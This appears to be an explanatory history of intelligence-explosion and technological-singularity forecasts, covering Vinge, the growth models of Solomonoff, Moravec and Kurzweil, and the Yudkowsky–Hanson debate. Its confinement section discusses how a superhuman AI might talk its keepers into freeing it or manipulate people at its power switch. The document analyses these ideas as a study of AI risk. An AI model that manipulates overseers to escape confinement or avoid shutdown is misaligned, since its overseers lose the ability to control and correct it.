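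Vinge called the combination of people with networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and expected it to be much easier than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and thought the internet might reach the singularity first. So far this looks wrong, because the systems that AI companies now use for research are machines in their own right, though people still direct them.

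Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would also be the safer path, but he ended up unsure. Amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

### Faster progress and the opaque wall

Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This adds to Good's argument, which gave no time scale. Vinge supported it with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test them against the world, whereas people can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By this analogy, minds that run such simulations even faster should bring a similar jump.

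The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show how fast it would be. It also works best for problems that a mind can solve by thinking. A researcher who has to grow a crop or build a chip factory must still wait for it, even if the ideas come quickly. Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", although growth would be faster than exponential if each generation took less time than the last. He doesn't seem to have had a particular curve in mind.

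Vinge gave no argument for the preceding step, from human-level machines to more intelligent ones. He wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Good had at least guessed that this would double the cost. In 1998, Max More questioned the step, saying that he found human-level AI plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Vinge responded with an interesting scenario in which nobody achieves even human-level AI, but this did not address More's doubt.

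Vinge was better on how people could design something cleverer than themselves. The moderator of the VISION-21 panel asked him this, and his answer is in the transcript in the NASA proceedings. He said that nobody could if designing a thing means understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But designers of the largest computer systems had begun to let their tools generate partial solutions, watch which ones worked and do more of that. The finished creature could be beyond its makers' understanding, as children are beyond their parents'. This fairly describes how developers now train neural networks, and it supplies a mechanism that Good's argument lacked.

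Vinge's last step was to describe the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt an "opaque wall" across the future. He put it more strongly in *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University dates to 1995, calling things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable".

Vinge's claim that the future after the singularity is unknowable can't be literally true, and he did not stick to it. Later in the essay he predicts that strongly superhuman minds will communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech and will copy and merge pieces of themselves, and he lists human extinction as one possible outcome. If that future were completely unknowable, he would have no grounds for these predictions, or for fearing it more than welcoming it.

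Hanson objected in 1998 that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still had the intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but he had come to find Hanson's view more and more plausible. He suggested that a superhuman might have a conscious part not much deeper than a person's, on top of extraordinarily good intuition. He was ready to defend the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which is much easier to believe than that superhumans would be unknowable and leaves room for forecasting.

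### The range of dates

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in about 15 years and the larger one in about 50, so hardware would match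 the brain in about 2007 or 2042, depending on the unknown computing power of a single neuron.

Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not say how much time he had allowed for this delay.

In 2003 Vinge still thought the range from 2005 to 2030 "reasonable". The thirty years ended in March 2023 without the event, but the range has four years left as of December 2026. No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, as he expected. The automated research that Chan and colleagues report is a beginning of what he described, though the systems don't yet match experienced researchers. His forecast could still come true on time, but Good's no longer can.

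### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like a human's that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* is a mind that differs from a human's in more than speed. He found it hard to say what that difference would be like, so he compared it to the difference between a dog and a human. Even if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of dog life would probably not add up to one human insight.

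The dog comparison shows that speed cannot make up for a missing capacity, but not that people are missing one. Hanson's reply about general understanding applies here too. A human-level mind may already have the capacity that dogs lack, and if so, enough time would let it reach most of what a better mind could.

Even weak superhumanity could change a great deal. Vinge's example is a mind that thinks a million times faster than people and so experiences a year in about half a minute of our time. The emulated workers in Hanson's 1998 model would be weakly superhuman at most, yet they transform the economy. But Vinge thought that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity, and his claims about unknowability depend on the strong form.

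### Competition and confinement

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Cade had made a similar argument about rival nations in 1966.

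This argument from competition works well for ordinary automation, where whoever gets it first is better off, but less well for the last step, to superhuman intelligence. If every government believed that the winner of the race would be destroyed along with everyone else, each would have a reason to stop and to check that the others had stopped too. A race would then occur only if somebody doubted the danger, expected to control the result, or couldn't tell what the others were doing. All of these are likely enough in practice, but Vinge did not argue for them. He went from the claim that people would be tempted to the claim that nobody could prevent it, without considering inspections or treaties.

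In his 2003 notes to the reprinted essay, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, with decades' worth of espionage compressed into the last few hours. A soft takeoff would leave time for planning and experiment. The possibility of planning is a little hard to reconcile with his claim that the singularity was inevitable, although he had already allowed in 1993 that people could influence the initial conditions.

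Vinge also considered whether people could contain superhuman machines if nobody could prevent them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed containment in *Engines of Creation* (1986). As Vinge reports the proposal, people would surround such machines with rules or physical barriers so that they could examine the results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and thought containment could not work.

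Vinge argued against relying on physical barriers by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, which would be only a few minutes for the masters, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Good had made much the same point in 1970 about a machine that manages the people at its power switch. Vinge also argued against relying on built-in rules. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

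The prisoner story assumes that the machine wants to get out and that its keepers act on advice they can't check. Drexler's proposal depends on checking, which is possible for some results. A keeper who asks only for a mathematical proof can test each line without trusting whoever wrote it. But a business plan or a new drug is much harder to check, and these are the things people would pay for. Vinge's argument about rules therefore seems the stronger of the two. It requires only that somebody will find confinement too expensive, not that confinement is impossible.

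Vinge also quickly dismissed Good's hope for a docile machine, writing that such a machine would not be humankind's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. But people would build the machine and might influence what it wants, whereas rabbits had no such role in making humans.

### How it might not happen

Vinge also considered what people would see if no singularity were coming. He allowed that Roger Penrose and John Searle might be right in their arguments against machine minds, or that neurons might be so powerful that computer hardware would fall far short of them. In either case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work it required. Chips would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up", and the result would be a golden age and the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something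 similar in 1969, though he noted that superhuman intelligence would upset his prediction.

In Vinge's account, automating design work starts the runaway, and progress stagnates if people fail to automate it. He says little about the intermediate case, in which people keep making steady progress with steadily better tools.

By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it. Under his half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million would then only double what the software could do, and exponential progress in chips would give linear progress in software. When he first stated the law, in the 1998 replies, he called it "a bungle" because he had no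 measure of effectiveness. Chalmers's later worry about scales of intelligence also applies here.

Vinge drew a testable prediction from this law. If programmers went on treating large systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods for very powerful hardware, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Developers of today's leading AI systems did turn to such methods, training neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand. By Vinge's test, this counts in favour of his forecast, although a method can overcome the software problem he feared and still have limits of its own.

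Vinge never regarded the singularity as certain. In a 2005 talk he called it "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* reports that he still thought it the most likely outcome in 2007. In his notes for the 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he suggested that humanity's chances of surviving the century might be worse without a singularity, because the threats from war and environmental damage would remain.

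## The mathematical models of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Vinge expected each generation of machines to arrive on a shorter time scale than the last, but he did not work out how much shorter. Three other authors wrote equations for this feedback. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, published his in 1985, eight years before Vinge's essay. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil followed between 1999 and 2005. Ord calls this literature "little-known", and he himself worked out a growth law and a justification for it before discovering that Kurzweil had proposed both in 2003.

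### Solomonoff's growing research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed milestones from the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956 to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. He was least sure when somebody would find a general theory of problem solving, and allowed one to fifty years for it. His mathematics covers only the period after people have built a machine about as good as a human at solving problems in fields such as computer science. Training that machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into another would cost very little. He thought about ten years would be enough to build ten thousand copies, which would match the human computer science community.

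Ord tells a simplified version of what happens next. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers do all the work that keeps the doubling going. After one doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half. When it ends, computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the four years are almost over.

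Solomonoff's own model also includes money. Let c be the size of the research community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation means that spending adds machines to the community, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set the constant a at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years. Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, and substituting that back gives

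dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term produces a finite-time singularity for any positive spending. For R = 1, where a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, Solomonoff put the infinite point 4.62 years away. For R = 0.1 he gave 11.11 years, and for R = 0.01, 21.51 years. Exact integration gives slightly shorter times of 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

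Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, they would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and the equations then reach infinity in about 2036. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that point, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

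There is reason to doubt even that, because Solomonoff's hundredfold growth comes where his equation is least believable. With R = 0.1, the community takes about five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold. It passes a hundredfold only six weeks before the infinite point, when the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. It is hard to see how anyone could design a new chip and equip a factory to make it in two weeks, however many researchers they had.

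The four-year sum depends on several assumptions, and Ord names most of the obstacles to them:

- Each doubling must take no more research than the last. In practice, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has needed more and more labour. If every doubling took one and a half times as much work as the one before, the total would be eight years instead of four, and at twice as much work there would be no explosion.
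- Money must not run short. Solomonoff includes the cost of buying computers but not the rising cost of developing and manufacturing each new generation.
- Computing must be able to get cheaper without limit. Solomonoff saw several technologies that could continue the trend for a while. For those nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".
- Thinking must be the only slow step, with no waiting for factories.

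In an afterthought to the article, Solomonoff wrote that his hardware estimate might be too low by a factor of three to ten. But he also thought he had overestimated, by at least as much, the size of the machine needed to match the community, because scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of a single machine would have full access to one another.

The machines in Solomonoff's equations become cheaper and more numerous, but not more intelligent. He listed a machine that could usefully work on improving itself as an earlier milestone, but the equations don't include it. His model shows that the runaway Good described might require only human-level machine researchers, rather than ultraintelligent ones, if people can copy them and their work makes the next copies cheaper.

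### Moravec's threshold

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) makes the more generous assumption that every addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. A better sorting algorithm might double what a computer can do, and a better circuit might double it again. If people working unaided add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, V becomes infinite in a finite time.

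Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He therefore weakened the assumption step by step. To his surprise, V = W² still produced a singularity, while V = W produced merely exponential growth. In 1999 he couldn't find the threshold between the two.

Ord restates the problem in terms of generation time, which is how long each generation of machines takes to produce its successor. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit. If it takes 1/n² years, infinitely many generations fit into about 1.64 years.

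| Years taken by the nth generation | Total after 10 | After 1,000 | After 1 million | After infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2.93 | 7.49 | 14.39 | Infinite |
| 1/n^1.01 | 2.90 | 7.25 | 13.48 | 100.58 |
| 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

After a million generations, the totals for 1/n and 1/n^1.01 differ by less than a year, but the 1/n total grows without limit while the other stays below 101 years.

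Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found how much successive generations must speed up to produce a singularity. Speeding up the nth generation by a factor of n log n is not enough, nor is n log n log log n or the same product with any further number of nested logarithms. But if the last factor in any of these products is raised to a power even slightly above 1, as in n(log n)^1.01, the total time for all generations becomes finite.

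Moravec himself worked with continuous growth, dA/dt = f(A), where the same threshold applies. Each small gain in A takes a time proportional to 1/f(A), so the total time is again a sum of reciprocals. When f(A) = A(1 + log A), the solution is a double exponential, e^(e^t − 1), which grows extremely fast but is finite at all times. When he squared the factor in brackets, the solution again became infinite in finite time, at t = 1. Each further logarithmic factor he included, without raising it to a power, added another exponential to the solution, making it triple and then quadruple.

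He wondered what function the infinite product would give, one "barely faster than linear" yet on the edge of a singularity. With the logarithms as he wrote them, the infinite product diverges to infinity for every A above 1, so it gives no such function, and the cases get closer and closer to the threshold without a last one.

Nobody could measure a real industry precisely enough to say which side of this threshold it was on, so the result is more useful as a check on models. Moravec's examples show that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. In the growth equation, every exponent above 1 leads to a singularity because the equation uses a power law.

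### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of progress in any evolutionary process, biological or technological, grows exponentially because each stage supplies the methods for the next. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The line curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was faster than exponential. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He counted five technologies behind this trend, from electromechanical calculators to integrated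 circuits. Each followed an S-curve, speeding up and then levelling off, at which point the next took over.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derived the double exponential in two ways. In one, he assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, which alone gives exponential growth. He then multiplied that rate by the resources people spend on computation, which he assumed also grow exponentially, and got a double exponential.

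The weak point in this derivation, as Sandberg found, is that Kurzweil's spending grows on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to knowledge. If knowledge makes the economy richer and the richer economy spends more on computers, spending belongs inside the feedback loop, and the equation then has a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's own statement of his law supports Sandberg, because it attributes the extra resources to the success of the process, a feedback that his equation leaves out.

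The other derivation uses a growth law that, in its simplest form, is

dA/dt = kA log A

With k = 1 and a starting value of 2, A reaches 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and about 27 quadrillion at t = 4, but it stays finite at every t. Kurzweil's appendix adds a further A to the right-hand side, which gives the same law as Moravec's double-exponential case.

Kurzweil defended this choice in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes. Moravec's results had shown how easily a singularity appears, and Vinge had already said in 1998 that his own argument did not need an infinite point. Kurzweil thought it was hard to justify theoretically a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to a power above 1. He compared knowledge to a network. If the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of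 its size, so the total value of a network of size n is proportional to n log n. He rejected the engineer Bob Metcalfe's estimate of n² as too high. He also thought the historical data matched a double exponential and found infinite knowledge hard to explain in a finite world.

The network argument is too loose to support Kurzweil's model. It concerns the value of a network to its users, but Kurzweil needs a claim about how fast knowledge produces more knowledge. Even for networks, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from a small power. Between a thousand users and a million, log n doubles and n^0.1 almost exactly doubles. The distinction matters because a growth rate of n × n^0.1 leads to a singularity, while a rate of n log n does not.

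A finite world is no reason to prefer Kurzweil's double exponential to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. If matter and energy are limited, both curves must eventually fail, because a double exponential also passes every finite limit, though there is no date by which it has passed them all.

Kurzweil's equations also don't change when machines begin to do the research. In prose, he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would invent ways to become more intelligent still. This is the feedback loop Good described, but Kurzweil used the same smooth curve for the mechanical calculators of 1900 and the superhuman scientists of the future. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge reasonably listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs.

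The curve does give dates that people can check. Kurzweil forecast that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his 2005 estimate of a human brain's capacity, and that in about 2049 it would buy the capacity of ten billion brains. According to the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own later data fall about a hundredfold short of 10^16. If that is right, computing has become cheaper more slowly than his double exponential predicts. This doesn't show that progress in AI has been slow, since better algorithms can make up for less computing power.

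### The quarrel over milestones

Kurzweil also used much broader evidence. The opening chapter of his 2005 book charts great events from the big bang to the internet, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. He said the data came from fifteen independent sources. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected the data, objected to how Kurzweil used them.

Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that two of the fourteen lists of milestones he had assembled were not independent. One had come to him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. The remaining twelve lists had strongly influenced both. Only Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar covered the whole period with its own dates. One of the weaker lists was a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average that Modis had calculated from thirteen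 of the others.

Even independent lists could share a bias. Sandberg points out that people have more information about recent times and that events close to them may seem more dramatic. If a historian picks events from eight billion years ago, four billion, two billion and so on because the recent past is more familiar, each gap will be half as long as the one before, and the chart will show acceleration whatever the real pace of change. This objection applies much less to Kurzweil's computing data, because calculations per second are a unit of measurement, which milestones lack.

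Modis had fitted an S-curve to the same milestones and placed the present about halfway up. He argued that all natural growth eventually levels off. To estimate when, he used Kurzweil's idea of a "knee", the point at which an exponential starts to look explosive, and compared the level at the knee with the final ceiling in cases such as oil production and world population. He concluded that growth after the knee is less than a hundredfold. But he had himself complained that nobody can define a knee rigorously, and his examples confirm this. The knee for world population is at 28% of the ceiling if the explosion began around 1950, but at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century.

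Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, added signs of saturation in American GDP, the number of internet users and the release dates of Microsoft Windows. Kurzweil replied, in a comment published with the chapter, that most of these examples had nothing to do with his law, which concerns the price and capacity of information technology. He had always accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and claimed that a new technology then takes over. He is right that Windows releases are irrelevant. Modis's better argument is that a chain of S-curves can itself level off, and four successful transitions from one computing technology to the next cannot rule that out.

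In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a later update, Modis wrote that an exponential trend would have produced new cosmic milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But what counts as a cosmic milestone is a matter of judgment, and someone impressed by the AI systems of the 2010s might have counted one.

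### Many models under one name

Sandberg's survey (Ord cites the 2013 version) covers about a dozen kinds of model, including those of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil. Some have very little in common apart from the word "singularity".

| Kind of model | What it describes | What the "singularity" is |
|---|---|---|
| Linear takeover | Machine intelligence rising at a steady rate | The moment when machines pass people |
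| Logistic growth | Knowledge approaching a ceiling | The midpoint, after which growth slows |
| City growth | Larger cities producing more per person | An infinite point that a city can't reach |
| Price adjustment | Supply and demand that can become chaotic | A horizon beyond which prediction fails |
| Solomonoff's model | AI researchers making computing cheaper | An infinite point in the equations |

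In the linear model, nothing accelerates, but machines may improve steadily for decades with little notice and then cross the narrow range of human ability quickly enough to surprise people. In the city model, growth runs into resource limits unless people innovate, and they must do so at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. Evidence for one of these models may therefore be irrelevant to another.

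Fitting a curve to history is risky even when the data are good. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they put in the title. Sandberg notes that population has not fitted the curve since 1970, and the date passed last month without the predicted growth. Gerald Hawkins, another author in the survey, used five data points to predict that great shifts in human thought would converge on 2053.

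Sandberg's most solid finding was that a model can produce radical growth even if returns increase only slightly. He thought very rapid growth would probably follow if people could copy minds cheaply, as Solomonoff assumed. But he doubted that long historical trends could be evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, because history has no example of smarter machines building still smarter ones.

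He also found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. He considered this perhaps the most important problem in the field and the hardest, because it seems to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least knowing some limit on their abilities and how fast those could grow. Solomonoff and Moravec had modelled computation getting cheaper and faster, and Kurzweil had modelled a trend. In 2026 Ord made a similar complaint about recent economic models, which mostly measure how efficiently AI systems use computing power. He calls what they describe a "labour explosion", and there is still no model of growing intelligence itself.

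## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson on how fast and how local the change would be

Sandberg complained that nobody had modelled the growth of intelligence itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written mainly about this growth since 1996, though mostly without equations. He is an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He came to expect that a single AI system might improve itself from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or even hours. The economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled an economy of emulated workers in 1998, also expected machine intelligence to transform the world, but thought the growth would spread across a whole economy. The two debated the question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared.

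### Yudkowsky's writings before the debate

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls finding a sentence about the singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he wrote an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*. He announced it in a message headed *Sites* (1996), promising to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and offering an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The essay repeats Vinge's idea of an opaque wall, but with more enthusiasm. It argues that a problem is only hard for a given level of intelligence, so a slightly smarter mind would find some seemingly impossible problems obvious.

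In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed founding an institution to bring about the Singularity, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) takes up the engineering problem of building an AI that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. Its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent very quickly and then has, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power. Yudkowsky described a slow takeoff as taking months or years and a hard takeoff as taking weeks or hours.

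Yudkowsky assumed a hard takeoff partly out of caution, as an engineer designs a bridge for more traffic than a cautious investor would count on. An AI that stays friendly through a takeoff of hours should also stay friendly through one of years. This is a good reason to design for a fast takeoff, but not evidence that one will happen. Yudkowsky recognized the distinction and wrote that he also thought a fast takeoff was the most likely case. His dates have not held up. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, he guessed in 2001 that seed AI would go critical between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

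### Seed AI and improving the improver

Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. The fullest explanation of the idea is in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2007), a chapter of more than a hundred pages. Before it was published, Yudkowsky (2006) told a mailing list that he had written it in 2002 and had since changed many of his opinions.

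Yudkowsky divides any process of improvement into an improver and a content base. In human history, the improver is the brain and the content is culture. Knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge, so culture accelerates, but the brains that find it stay much the same. He calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, a change to the content also changes the improver. If a seed AI found a better way of forming concepts, it would use that method to look for its next improvement.

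A chess program that learns from its own games gets better at chess, but its learning rule stays the same however well it plays. If it found a better learning rule, it would learn more from every later game, and perhaps from other subjects too.

Suppose that a system gains one unit of skill in its first month. What happens next depends on how much each month's work also speeds up its rate of gain:

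| Effect of each month's work on the improver | Total gain after 12 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 |
| 10% faster, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on | 14 | 72 |
| 10% faster every month | 21 | 3,035 |

The system in the middle row improves its improver, so it counts as strong self-improvement. But its gains shrink, as in Chalmers's example, and after five years it is only a fifth ahead of the system that never improved its improver. Whether a process is recursive therefore does not determine how large its gains are.

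In 2002 Yudkowsky was cautious about recursive self-improvement, which he called "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He thought a young seed AI could work only on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that its programmers supplied. He described four stages before the AI takes the lead. In the first, it is no more help than an ordinary compiler, the program that translates and tidies up code. In the second, it improves a handful of components. In the third, it does a significant part of the work, but human creativity still drives progress. In the fourth, it makes the same kinds of improvement as its programmers, but less well. Much of this resembles AI research in 2026 more closely than anything he wrote later about takeoffs of hours.

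### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, explains how steady progress could lead to a sudden jump. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. The key number, k, is the average number of new fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. As the team pulled out a control rod in small steps, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. When k reached 1.0006, the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

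For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If k is 0.9994, a single improvement leads to about 1,667 in all before the process dies out, but if k is 1.0006, the process never dies out. These values differ by only about 0.1 percent, so researchers could cross from one to the other without doing anything unusual.

Crossing the threshold doesn't make the process fast, though. Fermi's reaction was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons arrive about ten seconds late. Without them, a pile with the same k would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. In AI, the corresponding delay is the time each round of improvement takes. If each round took three months, like the training runs that Chan and colleagues describe, the pace of improvement would double about every 290 years at k = 1.0006. An explosion within hours needs either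 a much larger k or very short rounds. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because he imagined an AI rewriting its own code at the speed of its transistors.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because uranium atoms are all alike, while some improvements to a program are easier to find than others, and programmers tend to find the easy ones first. *Intelligence Explosion* recounts that Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified some of its own rules, which then made a few further modifications before its progress stalled. So k can fall below 1 again as a process uses up its opportunities for improvement.

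### Hanson's case

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected their 2008 posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" is their slang for a hard takeoff by a self-improving AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its risks deserved attention right away. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

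Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had any chance of working.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team worked on this for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He seemed as well placed as anyone to pull ahead of everyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped him much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and those usually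 come from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the tools did not change the brains of the people using them. He seems to have thought the tools made little difference, since a commenter on his post *Recursion, Magic* asked whether he believed that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive. If the tools helped that little, the loop was bound to die out, and Engelbart's failure is no guide to AI. But if they helped a great deal, then, as Hanson argued, a team with strong feedback and a long head start still did not take over anything.

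Hanson's wider evidence was a series of four changes in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. On this pattern, another change was due within a century or so. The transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month. That is at least 180 times faster than now, if the world economy currently doubles every fifteen years or so. Hanson therefore accepted that the change could be fast. He knew that four events were limited evidence for a forecast, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue as before.

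But no single farm or factory took over the world. Hanson thought this was mainly because neighbours could copy what a farmer or manufacturer knew, whereas the earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival. He listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning one round makes the next easier to win. It shrinks when competitors can learn from each other, share standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, above all "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. The list has held up better than anything else in the debate, because people can check most of the items on it.

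### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky did not think a self-improving AI belonged in the same class as farming and industry. He compared it to the first molecule that copied itself. For billions of years before that, a star that burned longer or brighter passed nothing on to other stars. The first self-copying molecule made imperfect copies, some of which copied themselves better, and this began a search for better designs. To predict this, an observer would have had to understand the mechanism rather than extend earlier trends.

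Yudkowsky distrusted trends in computing for the same reason. All the progress recorded under Moore's law came from human engineers, whose neurons ran at the same speed in every generation. He saw no reason for the trend to stay the same once much faster minds did the engineering. He declined to predict the shape of the new curve, but expected progress to speed up.

In his account of history, Yudkowsky distinguishes a process of improvement from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not alter how natural selection works. A few inventions did change the process itself, such as sex in biology and science among humans, and he wrote that "everything proceeds faster from there". An AI that could redesign itself completely could change every part of the process that improves it.

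Hanson drew predictions from Yudkowsky's view and tested them. If Yudkowsky were right, human culture should have brought a much larger jump in growth than farming or industry, but the three jumps look similar in size. Writing arrived at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, so Hanson attributed that revolution to networks of specialists.

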